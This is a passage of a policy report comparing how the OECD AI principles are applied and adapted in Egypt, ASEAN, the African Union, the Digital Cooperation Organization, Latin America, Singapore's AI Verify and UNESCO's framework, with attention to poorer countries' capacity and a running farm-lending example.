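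In Kenya's Kiambu County, cattle herders used an American-designed image tool to check whether their animals were malnourished. Its developers had trained it on Western breeds such as Holstein and Angus, which weigh more when healthy than local breeds such as Boran and Sahiwal. The tool repeatedly diagnosed healthy Kenyan cattle as malnourished. The herders didn't know what data the developers had used and came to distrust the tool.

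Under principle 1.3, the developers should have told users about the tool's limitations, and one sentence naming the breeds would have helped a lot. The company could easily have added it, but the herders had no means of demanding it. Tanzania's government had a similar problem with tools for deciding which roads to repair. Existing algorithms were trained on images of smooth American and European roads, whereas more than 95 percent of Tanzania's are partly paved dirt roads. The government worked with researchers to label local images by hand and train a new algorithm. The new algorithm suited Tanzania's roads, but a country with few researchers can do this for only a few systems.

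Importing countries still have some influence, because companies that only deploy a system are AI actors too. A regulator can't easily make a foreign company retrain its credit-scoring model, but it can forbid local banks to buy the model without documentation and a test on local borrowers. The country may also benefit from rules elsewhere. If the EU makes the developer keep records, a Kenyan bank can ask to see them, although it will learn little about Kenyan farmers from tests on European borrowers.

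Countries with large markets can demand more of technology companies. India makes platforms liable for some of their users' content, and the companies have accepted such conditions to keep access to Indian customers. Anthony and colleagues suggest that smaller countries bargain together, for instance through the African Union. Their combined market could be large enough that companies would accept conditions to stay in it, but only if the governments agree on what to demand and none of them offers a company easier terms.

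### What governments asked of the AI Policy Toolkit

Some of the most useful evidence on what governments need comes from the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, a website where officials answer questions about their country's AI policies, identify gaps and look up what other governments have done. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* documents how the organisation consulted governments and what it changed as a result.

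OECD and GPAI delegates sent written comments in November and December 2025. The OECD also held four regional workshops and 14 interviews with government officials and staff of development agencies, some of whom answered in writing.

| Region | Workshops | Interviews, January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Southeast Asia, August 2025 and March 2026 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | December 2025 | 5 |
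| Africa | March 2026 | 0 |
| Europe | None | 2 |
| Middle East | None | 1 |

#### Why the OECD dropped a questionnaire based on its principles

The OECD first drafted a questionnaire that followed its AI principles, but it was unclear where some questions belonged. Regulatory sandboxes could go under governance or the policy environment, and open data could go under research or in its own chapter. Ministries also divide their work by subject. An energy ministry is responsible for electricity, but it may be unclear which ministry is responsible for transparency.

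The OECD replaced that draft with six practical "pillars":

- governance and institutions
- research, investment and commercialisation
- energy, connectivity and computing
- data governance
- adoption and use
- human capital and education

African participants strongly supported the OECD's decision to split its broad language about an "inclusive ecosystem" into subjects such as computing, data and research, which they found easier to act on. Officials in several regions also wanted guidance rather than an audit against an international standard. In the interviews, most of them said it was straightforward to match national plans to the principles. They had more trouble working out which policies they lacked and how to carry out a strategy with little money and few lawyers and technicians, a problem that some Adherents had already raised in 2023.

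The new layout is probably easier to use, but it makes the five principles less prominent. No pillar is named after fairness or human rights, and the requirements for transparency and accountability are in the "adoption and use" pillar. The OECD links each pillar to the relevant principles, but a government can complete the pillars on computing and research without answering any question about how people can hold an AI system's owner to account. Within each pillar, the questions start with strategies and mandates and end with oversight, enforcement and evaluation, so officials who stop halfway will miss the parts that matter most to the farmer.

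#### What each region wanted

Participants in the Africa workshop wanted practical guidance that governments with few technical staff could use straight away. They asked the OECD to acknowledge limited resources in its recommendations. For example, a suggestion to set up an AI inspectorate is of little use to a ministry with two computer scientists unless it includes the first steps they should take.

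Southeast Asian participants approved the six pillars but wanted more advice on particular sectors. Interviewees in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East mentioned health, farming and education. Workshop participants also asked for recent policy examples with their year of publication. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 post by four of its staff, adds that participants in Bangkok wanted help deciding the order in which to fill gaps.

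Participants from Latin America and the Caribbean asked for a tool that would guide governments without grading them. They did not want an unanswered question to count as a failure, and they liked the option of filling in the questionnaire gradually with other ministries. The OECD chose four possible answers: "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes/Implemented". This avoids a numerical score, but "No/Don't know" covers both a country without a data protection law and one whose official doesn't know whether such a law exists.

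Interviewees from richer countries, by contrast, mostly knew their priorities and wanted details of how other governments had enforced and evaluated their policies.

#### How much the consultations can show

These requests are consistent with each other, and they come from officials who would have to do the work. But the OECD is reporting on its own project and chose which comments to publish. The rules of the discussions bar it from naming countries, so outsiders can't check whether the African requests came from Egypt and South Africa or from much poorer states. The document lists no interviewee for Africa, where resources are often scarcest. It also attributes one design change partly to workshops in the Middle East and North Africa, but lists no workshop for that region.

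The OECD did not run a full trial of the Toolkit before its first release, so the consultations show what officials wanted but not whether the Toolkit helps them. The policy examples may be a weak point because they come mainly from the OECD's policy database, whose entries the OECD does not check for effectiveness. The OECD acknowledges that it needs more examples from lower-income and non-member economies.

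For now, the OECD leaves out of the questionnaire any policy priority for which it has no relevant example. It publishes a list of these omissions, but the rule works against countries with unusual needs. If nobody has yet documented a government's most urgent problem, the questionnaire will have no question about it.

The four OECD staff members conclude that the challenge is no longer to define principles but to make them work in practice. The consultations support the view that putting them into practice is a challenge. It is too optimistic, though, to say that defining them no longer is, because a regulator who wants to test a credit score for fairness still has to choose a definition of fairness, and having more staff or computers won't settle which one to use.

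### Egypt as a test case

Egypt adhered to the Recommendation in March 2021, before any other Arab or African country. The OECD published its review of the country's AI policy in May 2024, using the 2019 version of the principles and interviews from 2022. The review contains plenty of criticism, even though it was part of a co-operation programme between Egypt and the OECD and the ministry responsible for AI helped with it.

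#### What the OECD found

To assess how Egypt applies the five principles, the OECD relied mainly on the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI, which the country's AI council launched in 2023. The Charter has 13 general principles and 16 guidelines for carrying them out. Under the Charter, developers should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and anyone harmed by a system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The passage on challenging results closely follows the OECD's own. The Charter also contains ideas that the OECD text lacks, such as a demand that foreign AI systems observe local customs and norms.

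The Charter itself needed little money, but its promises on privacy and accountability rely on Egypt's data protection law of 2020. When the OECD wrote its review, the government had not issued the regulations needed to enforce that law, and the planned data protection centre was not yet working. The OECD also advised Egypt to give companies more detailed guidance and to put the Charter's values into enforceable rules. The review's discussion of principle 1.2 mentions concerns about facial recognition in many countries but does not examine how Egyptian security agencies use it.

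The OECD found larger shortages when it examined the recommendations for governments. The table lists some of its findings alongside later plans and actions.

| Subject | The OECD's findings in 2024 | Later plans and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Research (2.1) | Two calls for AI projects, in 2019 and 2020, with grants of about $100,000 each; no regular AI fund | Plan for a national foundation model |
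| Digital ecosystem (2.2) | Some supercomputers, but no inventory of computing power suitable for AI | Infrastructure is a pillar of the 2025–2030 strategy |
| Policy and rules (2.3) | No AI law, and a data protection law that nobody could enforce | Data regulations in force; AI law in preparation |
| Skills (2.4) | 1.8% of people had advanced digital skills, the lowest share among Arab states | Target of 30,000 AI experts by 2030 |
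| International co-operation (2.5) | Chair of the African Union's and Arab League's AI working groups | Work with the OECD on another AI strategy |

Some of these problems make others worse. Small companies that can't afford their own AI chips could rent computing power abroad, but Egyptian rules prevent them from sending some data to foreign servers. Imported chips also became much harder to afford after early 2022, when the Egyptian pound lost about half its value against the dollar, roughly doubling their price in pounds.

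Training more people may not be enough either. Only 66 percent of Egypt's graduates in information and communications technology had jobs in 2021, and more AI specialists left the country that year than arrived. If there is no interesting work at home, some of the 30,000 new experts will probably leave too. The OECD recommended national research centres partly to give them a reason to stay.

#### What has happened since

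The clearest progress is on data protection. The communications ministry issued the missing regulations in November 2025, more than five years after the law, though the law had set a six-month deadline. The data protection centre has also published guidance on subjects such as consent, according to *Egypt’s PDPL*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Companies had until 1 November 2026 to comply, which for many activities meant getting a licence from the centre.

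*As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), an analysis by the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, points out that the rules on licences conflict. The law gives the centre 90 days to decide on a complete application, but the regulations allow 90 working days. If the centre doesn't reply in time, the application counts as rejected.

Suppose the company behind the farm-lending score submitted a complete application on 1 July 2026. Under the law, it could expect a decision by 29 September. If the office took ninety working days, at five a week and with no public holidays, the decision would come in early November, after the compliance deadline. The company could therefore miss the deadline because the office was slow, and no one could judge from its rejection how well it protected farmers' data.

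Lack of money doesn't fully explain the five-year delay. Writing regulations takes lawyers and political attention, but the government produced two AI strategies in the meantime. Egyptian officials had also told the OECD that too much data protection might make it harder to train AI systems. The licensing problem looks more like a lack of capacity, since a new office has to process applications from across the economy. Even so, clearer drafting would have cost very little.

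Egypt still governs AI itself mainly through guidance. In March 2026 its AI council released a guide to AI governance and guidelines on generative AI. Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* reports that the government wants to use this experience to write an AI law. Legal 500, a reference guide for lawyers, describes a draft law being prepared that would create a regulator, and says Egypt has no general legal duty of transparency for AI. A refused farmer in Egypt can therefore quote the Charter, but it gives her no general legal right to an explanation.

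*An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), by the Egyptian free-expression group AFTE, calls for concrete, enforceable obligations that would let people seek redress, instead of general references to human rights. AFTE judges mainly against the EU's AI Act, so it was bound to find voluntary guidelines inadequate. But the OECD, using its own principles, had also called for enforceable rules.

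AFTE and the government disagree about who helped shape Egypt's policy. AFTE found that the national AI centre had consulted companies, technical experts and public bodies but not parliament or civil society. In its entry in the OECD policy database, the government reports public consultations and names business, academia and the technical community as participants, but not civil society, which the OECD had advised Egypt to involve more.

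In *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, Farahat (2026) considers Egypt ready to use AI in those fields but calls for comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and ethics. Farahat, a lawyer, was lead expert for a UNESCO assessment of the country's readiness. Even a country that is ready to use AI may give its people few ways to challenge an algorithm.

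In September 2026, Egypt's planning minister announced that the country had begun work with the OECD on a five-year AI strategy (Business Today Egypt, *Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy*, 2026). Egypt already had a strategy for 2025 to 2030, and according to Middle East AI News, it was unclear whether the new work would extend it, replace it or follow it. A third strategy document would add little unless it came with money. The OECD found that Egypt's first strategy had no dedicated public budget and that other ministries had no clear mandate to contribute to AI projects.

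Egypt is poorer than any other Adherent, but it has large universities, supercomputers and a sizeable technology industry. After adhering to the principles, it took about two years to publish a charter based on them and more than four and a half to put its data protection rules into force. A country with far fewer lawyers and engineers might need longer, unless it started with a few simple duties.

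### Do poorer countries need a different agenda?

More money and training would help poorer countries carry out the existing principles. Anthony and colleagues argue that the agenda also has to change, because it reflects the priorities of rich countries. They say people in the global South often worry less about an advanced AI system failing than about being excluded from AI's benefits while foreign companies profit from their data and labour.

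One of their examples concerns contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some showing murder or child abuse, so that AI systems can learn to recognise such material. Many have little or no access to counselling. A safety test on the finished system could give excellent results without revealing how the company treated them.

Ride-hailing software is another example. Uber designed its system for Americans who wanted to supplement their earnings during a recession. In some countries that imported the model, taxi drivers already belonged to networks and unions. Even when the software functioned as intended, it weakened the drivers' ability to organise and to complain together about how it worked, because it assigned jobs to each driver individually.

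Defenders of the Recommendation can reply that it already covers these subjects. Principle 1.1 covers inequality and inclusion, and the recommendations to governments cover infrastructure, skills and co-operation with developing countries. The labour rights in principle 1.2 apply throughout the AI lifecycle, including when people collect and prepare data. The Carnegie paper appeared on 30 April 2024, three days before the Council strengthened the wording on inclusion and labour rights.

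The reply is a good answer to the charge that the text omits these subjects. A Kenyan union could cite principle 1.2 on behalf of the workers who label violent images, and the OECD's 2026 guidance for companies also covers their data suppliers. The African workshop is also some evidence that a wholly new agenda isn't needed, since participants confirmed that the six pillars were relevant. But the OECD had asked them to comment on a list it had already drafted, and they might have produced a different one if they had written their own.

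The risks facing rich and poor countries also overlap. Anthony and colleagues themselves write that marginalised people in Europe and North America can suffer the same harms. The OECD's staff cite fraud, synthetic media and attacks on computer systems as AI risks that are already visible, and a country with few security specialists has at least as much reason to fear these as a rich one does. The principles can therefore cover both sets of concerns, but the Recommendation does not rank them, so a government with ten qualified officials has to decide which to deal with first.

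The reply fails on who should pay and who should act. Under the Recommendation, each government should consider investing in its own research, data and computing. The text includes no amount that richer Adherents should contribute elsewhere, and no request that they make their companies answer complaints from foreign users. Anthony and colleagues propose that the United States and other exporting countries create safeguards for the AI that their companies sell abroad. An exporting government could, for example, require developers to tell every buyer which populations or breeds of cattle their training data covered. This would be consistent with principle 1.3 as it stands and would cost the importing country nothing.

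## What have regions kept, dropped and added in their own texts?

Since 2023, governments in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East have agreed on their own AI texts. Most of these texts keep the OECD's ideas about fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. They differ most over the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, which African governments kept and Southeast Asian governments left out of their principles. They also pay more attention to culture, control over data and economic development than the OECD's five principles do.

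### Who wrote the texts, and what force they have

The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, adopted a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics on 2 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Principles and design requirements in ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The Guide is voluntary and mainly advises companies and other organisations that develop or use AI. ASEAN's magazine presented it as *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. In the Guide, ASEAN (2024) cites the Recommendation as an example of existing work on AI but argues that the region's policymakers still lacked a common standard between governments. The ministers left generative AI for a later supplement, which was released in January 2025 (ASEAN (2025)).

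The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. The union's Commission led the drafting, with African experts and technical support from UNESCO. The strategy calls on the union's 55 members to write national AI strategies and laws, but it can't compel them. It describes the OECD's Recommendation only briefly and relies much more on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives the strategy's implementation period as 2025 to 2030. Some national strategies, such as Egypt's first, are older than the continental one, so the number of African countries with a national strategy is a poor measure of the continental strategy's effect.

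Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean issued the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) after a two-day meeting in Chile that October. Twenty countries signed it, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The African Union notes that the declaration draws on UNESCO's Recommendation. Its clearest results in the first three years have been further meetings and plans. Seventeen governments continued the process in Cartagena in August 2024, according to a declaration published by Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024). A roadmap followed in Montevideo the same year, according to BABL AI's *Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago*, a company blog. In June 2026 ministers met in Santo Domingo and approved another roadmap, for 2026 and 2027. It covers regulation, the future of work, vulnerable groups and the environment,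 among other subjects, according to the summary in the OECD's *Declaración de Santiago* entry.

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Saudi Arabia, published its *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025) after its 16 member states adopted them. Its secretariat developed the framework with Access Partnership, a consultancy. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI* (2024) records that an earlier draft had six principles and treated oversight as part of accountability. The final version adds a seventh principle, on human autonomy and oversight. The DCO lists the OECD's principles among 14 international frameworks it took into account.

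The DCO's members include Bangladesh, Nigeria and Pakistan, all among the world's most populous countries, and two low-income countries, The Gambia and Rwanda. None of the five has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation. Governments in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa are evidently willing to accept principles on fairness, transparency and accountability when another organisation offers them. This is better evidence of acceptance, the first test of regional adaptation, than the OECD's list of Adherents provides for those regions. It doesn't show that these governments would accept the parts of the OECD text that the DCO left out.

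None of these texts gives a refused farmer a legal claim against the bank, though their wording can suggest otherwise. The DCO writes that companies "must" obtain consent and look for bias, where the OECD Council wrote "should", but the DCO also calls its principles a roadmap that is "not intended to be restrictive".

### What the texts keep and change

The table compares three of the texts with the main elements of the five principles. "New" means that a text goes clearly beyond those principles. The table omits the Latin American declarations because most of their practical commitments are for governments to work together.

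| Element | ASEAN Guide | African Union strategy | DCO Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being (1.1) | Reworded: benefits for human society | Kept, with "cultural renaissance" added | Reworded: social benefit |
| Environment (1.1) | Kept: estimate and reduce energy use | Kept | Expanded into a separate principle |
| Rule of law and democratic values (1.2) | Absent from the principles | Kept, as a task for governments | Absent from the principles |
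| Human rights (1.2) | Absent from the principles | Kept, with reference to the African Charter | Kept throughout |
| Fairness and non-discrimination (1.2) | Kept, with advice on testing | Kept, with a longer list of protected groups | Kept, including indirect discrimination |
| Labour rights (1.2) | Reworded: training and job redesign | Reworded: possible protection for gig workers | Reworded: retraining |
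| Privacy (1.2) | Kept, with reference to national laws | Kept | Kept and widened |
| Explaining a result (1.3) | Kept, with examples | Kept | Kept |
| Challenging a result (1.3) | Reworded: review by a person | Reworded: independent bodies and remedies | Kept |
| Robustness, security and safety (1.4) | Kept, as two principles | Kept, through technical standards | Kept, under other headings |
| Overriding a faulty system (1.4) | Reworded: people intervene or the system disengages | Reworded: human control | Kept almost word for word |
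| Accountability (1.5) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Culture and language | New: local norms and local-language data | New: African languages, heritage and Ubuntu | New: protection of cultural life |
| Control over data | Reworded: easier transfers between countries | New: African management of African data | Reworded: each person's control |
| Development goals | Reworded: start-ups, skills and research | New: Agenda 2063, the union's development plan | New: fairer access to AI between countries |

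In several places the regional version is more specific than the original. ASEAN distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A person may make each decision using AI recommendations, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to run alone. The choice depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. In the farm-lending example, loan officers can overrule the score but rarely do. ASEAN warns about this habit, which it calls the "rubber stamping risk", and wants staff to understand a recommendation before they approve it.

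ASEAN also suggests giving borrowers explanations they could use. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her average debt had been 15 percent lower. ASEAN advises developers to avoid using characteristics such as gender and ethnicity to make decisions, but encourages them to use the same characteristics to check the results for bias. A bank that never recorded applicants' ethnic groups could not run that check for ethnicity. Adherents had asked the OECD for this kind of practical advice in 2023.

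Other changes weaken a safeguard. When the OECD Council added disinformation to principle 1.2 in 2024, it also told AI actors to respect freedom of expression. The DCO's passage on disinformation requires companies to ensure the "veracity" of the information their systems generate or spread, but doesn't mention freedom of expression. This would make the DCO's version easier to use for a regulator who wanted to stop a chatbot from repeating accurate criticism of a ministry.

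### The rule of law, human rights and democratic values

The OECD Council opened principle 1.2 with four things that AI actors should respect. The next table shows what became of them.

| Text | Wording | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values" | AI actors |
| ASEAN | "human-centred values" and "benefits for human society" | Developers and deployers |
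| African Union | "ethical principles, democratic values, human rights and the rule of law" | Governments and regional bodies |
| DCO | "human dignity, individual freedoms, and social justice" | Developers and deployers |

The OECD asks AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and human-centred values. ASEAN kept only human-centred values, and gave well-being, nutrition and happiness as examples of the benefits AI should bring. The African Union kept the other three but gave the task to lawmakers. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) mentions human rights on almost every page of its principles, but refers to the rule of law and democracy only in an annex that summarises other organisations' texts.

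The differences matter if a local official asks the bank for farmers' call records to find out who has been phoning an opposition party. Under the OECD text, the bank should respect the farmers' rights and democratic values. Under the ASEAN Guide, it should follow data protection law and ethical principles, so it would have a weaker reason to refuse if national law allowed the request. The African Union names unlawful surveillance as a threat to democracy, but it addresses its strategy to the official's government more than to the bank. A bank in a DCO country could cite human rights and the DCO's unusually broad account of privacy, which covers people's associations as well as their data.

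Neither the political systems of ASEAN's members nor the intended audience fully explains the omission. The members include one-party states and an absolute monarchy, but they had already accepted these terms in the ASEAN Charter of 2008, which names democracy, the rule of law and human rights among the organisation's purposes. The drafters may have thought that such language didn't belong in advice to businesses, but the OECD's principles also apply to businesses.

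The OECD's policy database doesn't show the omission. Its entry for the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* links the Guide to principle 1.2, whose heading begins with respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The link is defensible, because 1.2 also covers fairness and privacy. But the entry doesn't link the Guide to principle 1.5, on accountability, although "accountability and integrity" is one of ASEAN's seven principles. Counting these links to measure agreement between regions would therefore overstate ASEAN's agreement with 1.2 and understate its agreement with 1.5.

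### Labour, culture, data and development

Principle 1.2 refers to internationally recognised labour rights, which include the right to form a union. None of the three regional texts includes these rights in its principles. ASEAN and the DCO want employers to assess how AI affects jobs and to retrain staff, which helps workers whose jobs are changing but gives them no way to resist bad conditions. The African Union comes closer by suggesting that national laws may need to protect gig and platform workers.

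The gap is clearest for people who label data, such as the contract workers who review violent images in the Philippines, an ASEAN member. ASEAN advises companies to give labellers clear guidelines and train them to notice their own biases. This advice should improve the labels but doesn't address the harm the work can do to labellers.

All three organisations say much more about culture than the OECD, which lists "diversity" among the values in 1.2 without explaining it. ASEAN tells companies to consider local norms, because a product that people accept in one country may offend people in another. It also wants developers to train systems on enough data in the relevant languages. The African Union warns that AI could misrepresent indigenous knowledge or take it without permission. It names Ubuntu as a value to respect and describes it as putting the "collective community over individuality".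 This is a stronger claim than Mhlambi's account of people as members of relationships.

Respect for culture can conflict with fairness. The DCO wants AI to produce consistent results across groups while respecting "local values", but doesn't explain what a company should do if a local value is discriminatory. Its examples of protected characteristics include gender, race and disability but not religion or political opinion, both of which the African Union names. Because the DCO's list only gives examples, the omission doesn't permit a lender to penalise a religious minority, but a lawyer for that minority would prefer the African Union's explicit wording.

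The regions differ more sharply on control over data. The African Union objects that a handful of companies now have most of the data about Africa's people. It wants African countries to manage their own data and to pool some of it for AI projects. ASEAN emphasises easier data transfers between countries, so that companies can get more training data. The DCO focuses on people's control over their own information. In August 2026 it also published *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, with a warning that the report doesn't commit member states.

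The African Union acknowledges that data sovereignty rules, along with slow connections, make it harder for African researchers to use powerful computers abroad. By the union's figures, Africa has about 15 percent of the world's population but only 1.8 percent of its large data centres. A country that keeps its data at home before it has somewhere to process them may protect its citizens but hold back its developers.

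The African Union also emphasizes development far more than the OECD does. Its first guiding principle, "Local First", is that AI in Africa should address African problems such as food security and health care. It names agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors, and describes uses such as giving farmers access to financial services. It asks foreign partners to help pay for data, computing and skills, though it can't make them contribute. The Recommendation contains no such request to richer Adherents. The union also admits that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

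### Where the shared ideas came from

ASEAN, the African Union and the DCO use headings similar to the OECD's, but they could have taken them from many other sources. Most of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected before the OECD adopted its text already called for transparency and fairness.

Unusual phrases are better evidence, and several point to the OECD:

- The African Union writes that AI should promote "inclusive growth, sustainable development, well-being and cultural renaissance". The first three items match the heading of principle 1.1 in the same order. The G20 used that heading too, so the phrase may have reached Africa through the G20.
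- The DCO wants people to be able to "override, repair, or decommission" a system that does damage or shows "undesired behavior". The OECD Council added a passage with the same verbs in May 2024, and the G20 text doesn't contain it. This is the strongest sign of direct borrowing.
- ASEAN's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's earlier work closely, down to the "real and/or virtual environments".

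Some phrases in the regional texts don't come from the OECD. ASEAN's definition of an AI actor is almost identical to UNESCO's and, unlike the OECD's, expressly includes end-users. The DCO seems to have borrowed from ASEAN. Both recommend "outcome-based explanations" when nobody can explain how a model works, and they give the same two examples of technologies that protect privacy. The African Union wrote its own definition of AI, about computers that simulate human intelligence, instead of using the OECD's definition, which is the part of the OECD text that lawmakers elsewhere have copied most.

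The general headings were therefore already in common use before the Recommendation, but some of the exact wording comes from the OECD. Copied wording can also go out of date. In 2025 the DCO still printed the OECD's 2019 definition, with its "human-defined objectives", more than a year after the OECD had replaced it.

A regional text can also depend heavily on one member. ASEAN adapted its risk assessment form from a Singaporean one, and three of its six case studies are of Singaporean organisations. Singapore is by far the richest country in ASEAN and the only one that adheres to the OECD Principles. Even a guide from their own region may assume more staff and money than Laos or Cambodia have, although ASEAN tells smaller companies that they can skip the larger committees and concentrate on the main risks.

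### How Singapore tests AI systems

Comparing texts can show which ideas have spread, but not whether any company has changed how it treats people. Singapore has gone further than most countries in turning AI principles into checks that a company can run. Its media and technology regulator developed AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit, and in 2023 made the software open-source and set up a foundation so that developers elsewhere could help improve it.

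According to ASEAN, AI Verify has two parts. Technical tests measure a system's explainability, fairness and robustness. Process checks cover matters that software can't measure by itself, such as transparency, security, accountability, data governance and human-centricity. For the farm lender, the fairness test would compare the software's results across groups of applicants. The robustness test could use records with weeks of missing calls, as might happen after a flood. For accountability, the bank would have to look for evidence such as the name of the person responsible for the score.

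These checks are much more specific than the principles. They can measure the gap in approvals between valley and hill farmers, but the bank still has to make the hardest decision, which is whether that gap is unfair. ASEAN also notes that most explanation tools, including AI Verify's, produce technical results for data scientists, so someone would still need to explain them to a farmer. The toolkit is also voluntary, so even a lender with a lot to hide can decline to use it.

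ASEAN's case studies give some evidence of what organisations do in practice. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up, built a system that predicts patients' bills at four hospitals with 82 percent accuracy. Hospital staff can check which factors contributed to a prediction, and clients can raise concerns about the results. Singapore's government lets its teams experiment internally with products based on large language models without permission, but they need approval from a central group before outside users test a product and again before full release.

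An outsider could check whether the government's two approvals take place. The company's account is harder to rely on, because ASEAN wants the case studies to help organisations promote themselves. UCARE.AI's case study also presents machine predictions as a way to avoid human bias, although ASEAN warns elsewhere in the Guide that AI systems can reproduce the biases of the people and data behind them. None of the case studies compares how customers were treated before and after a company adopted the Guide.

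### UNESCO's route to wide acceptance

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI unanimously in November 2021. They included China, India, Russia and nearly every low-income country, none of which has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation. Both texts are soft law, but UNESCO's General Conference adopted its text for all members at once, whereas each country outside the OECD has to decide to adhere and notify the organisation. Far more governments have therefore accepted UNESCO's text, but an individual OECD adherence is a clearer sign that a government chose to accept the principles.

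The most important gap in UNESCO's membership is the United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based. It was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The United States has supported the OECD text from the beginning, though its support has become less certain.

UNESCO's text is several times as long as the OECD's. The African Union summarises the UNESCO text as ten principles, including human autonomy, the prevention of harm, sustainability and inclusion. Further chapters set out what governments should do about subjects such as gender, culture, education and work. A ministry of culture or education can act on this detail, whereas the OECD text has only a phrase on such subjects. But the length also makes UNESCO's text harder to remember, and harder for lawmakers to copy than a two-sentence definition.

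UNESCO's text is stricter on some subjects. It states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the OECD's principles don't explicitly rule out. China and other governments that watch their citizens closely still joined the consensus. Because a government can accept the ban without changing anything, near-universal acceptance is weak evidence of how governments act.

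UNESCO follows up mainly through its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a review of whether a country has what it needs to use AI ethically. UNESCO carries out the review with each country's government and local experts. Together they look at laws, social conditions, the economy, education and infrastructure, and then recommend improvements. A second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, helps the team behind a single project consider whom it might harm. A government could use the first to discover that it has no office to hear complaints about automated decisions, and the bank could use the second before buying the scoring software.

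Country-by-country assessment suits poorer states better than the OECD.AI Index, which covers only OECD members. It can also reveal problems that international statistics would miss, such as a data protection law without regulations to enforce it. But it is slow, depends on a government's willingness to take part, and produces findings that are harder to compare between countries. It also measures readiness rather than how people are treated. Egypt has adhered to the OECD's principles and undergone UNESCO's assessment, but someone refused a loan there still has no general right to an explanation.

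UNESCO may owe as much of its influence to its help with drafting as to its membership, because officials who have worked with an organisation for years are likely to start from its text. The African Union Commission credited UNESCO with financial and technical support in an earlier version of its strategy, the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). UNESCO had also surveyed the needs of 32 African countries in 2021 and brought seven Southern African countries together in 2022 to agree on a statement about AI.

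In Latin America, UNESCO's text was also easier for governments to build on as a group. Of the 17 governments at the Cartagena meeting, only six were certainly Adherents to the OECD's Recommendation: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru. Others, such as Cuba and Honduras, had accepted UNESCO's text but not the OECD's. The six did not have to give up anything to build on UNESCO's text. A Chilean regulator, for example, can take the definition of an AI system from the OECD, use UNESCO's assessment to find gaps in the law, and work with neighbouring countries under the Santiago process.
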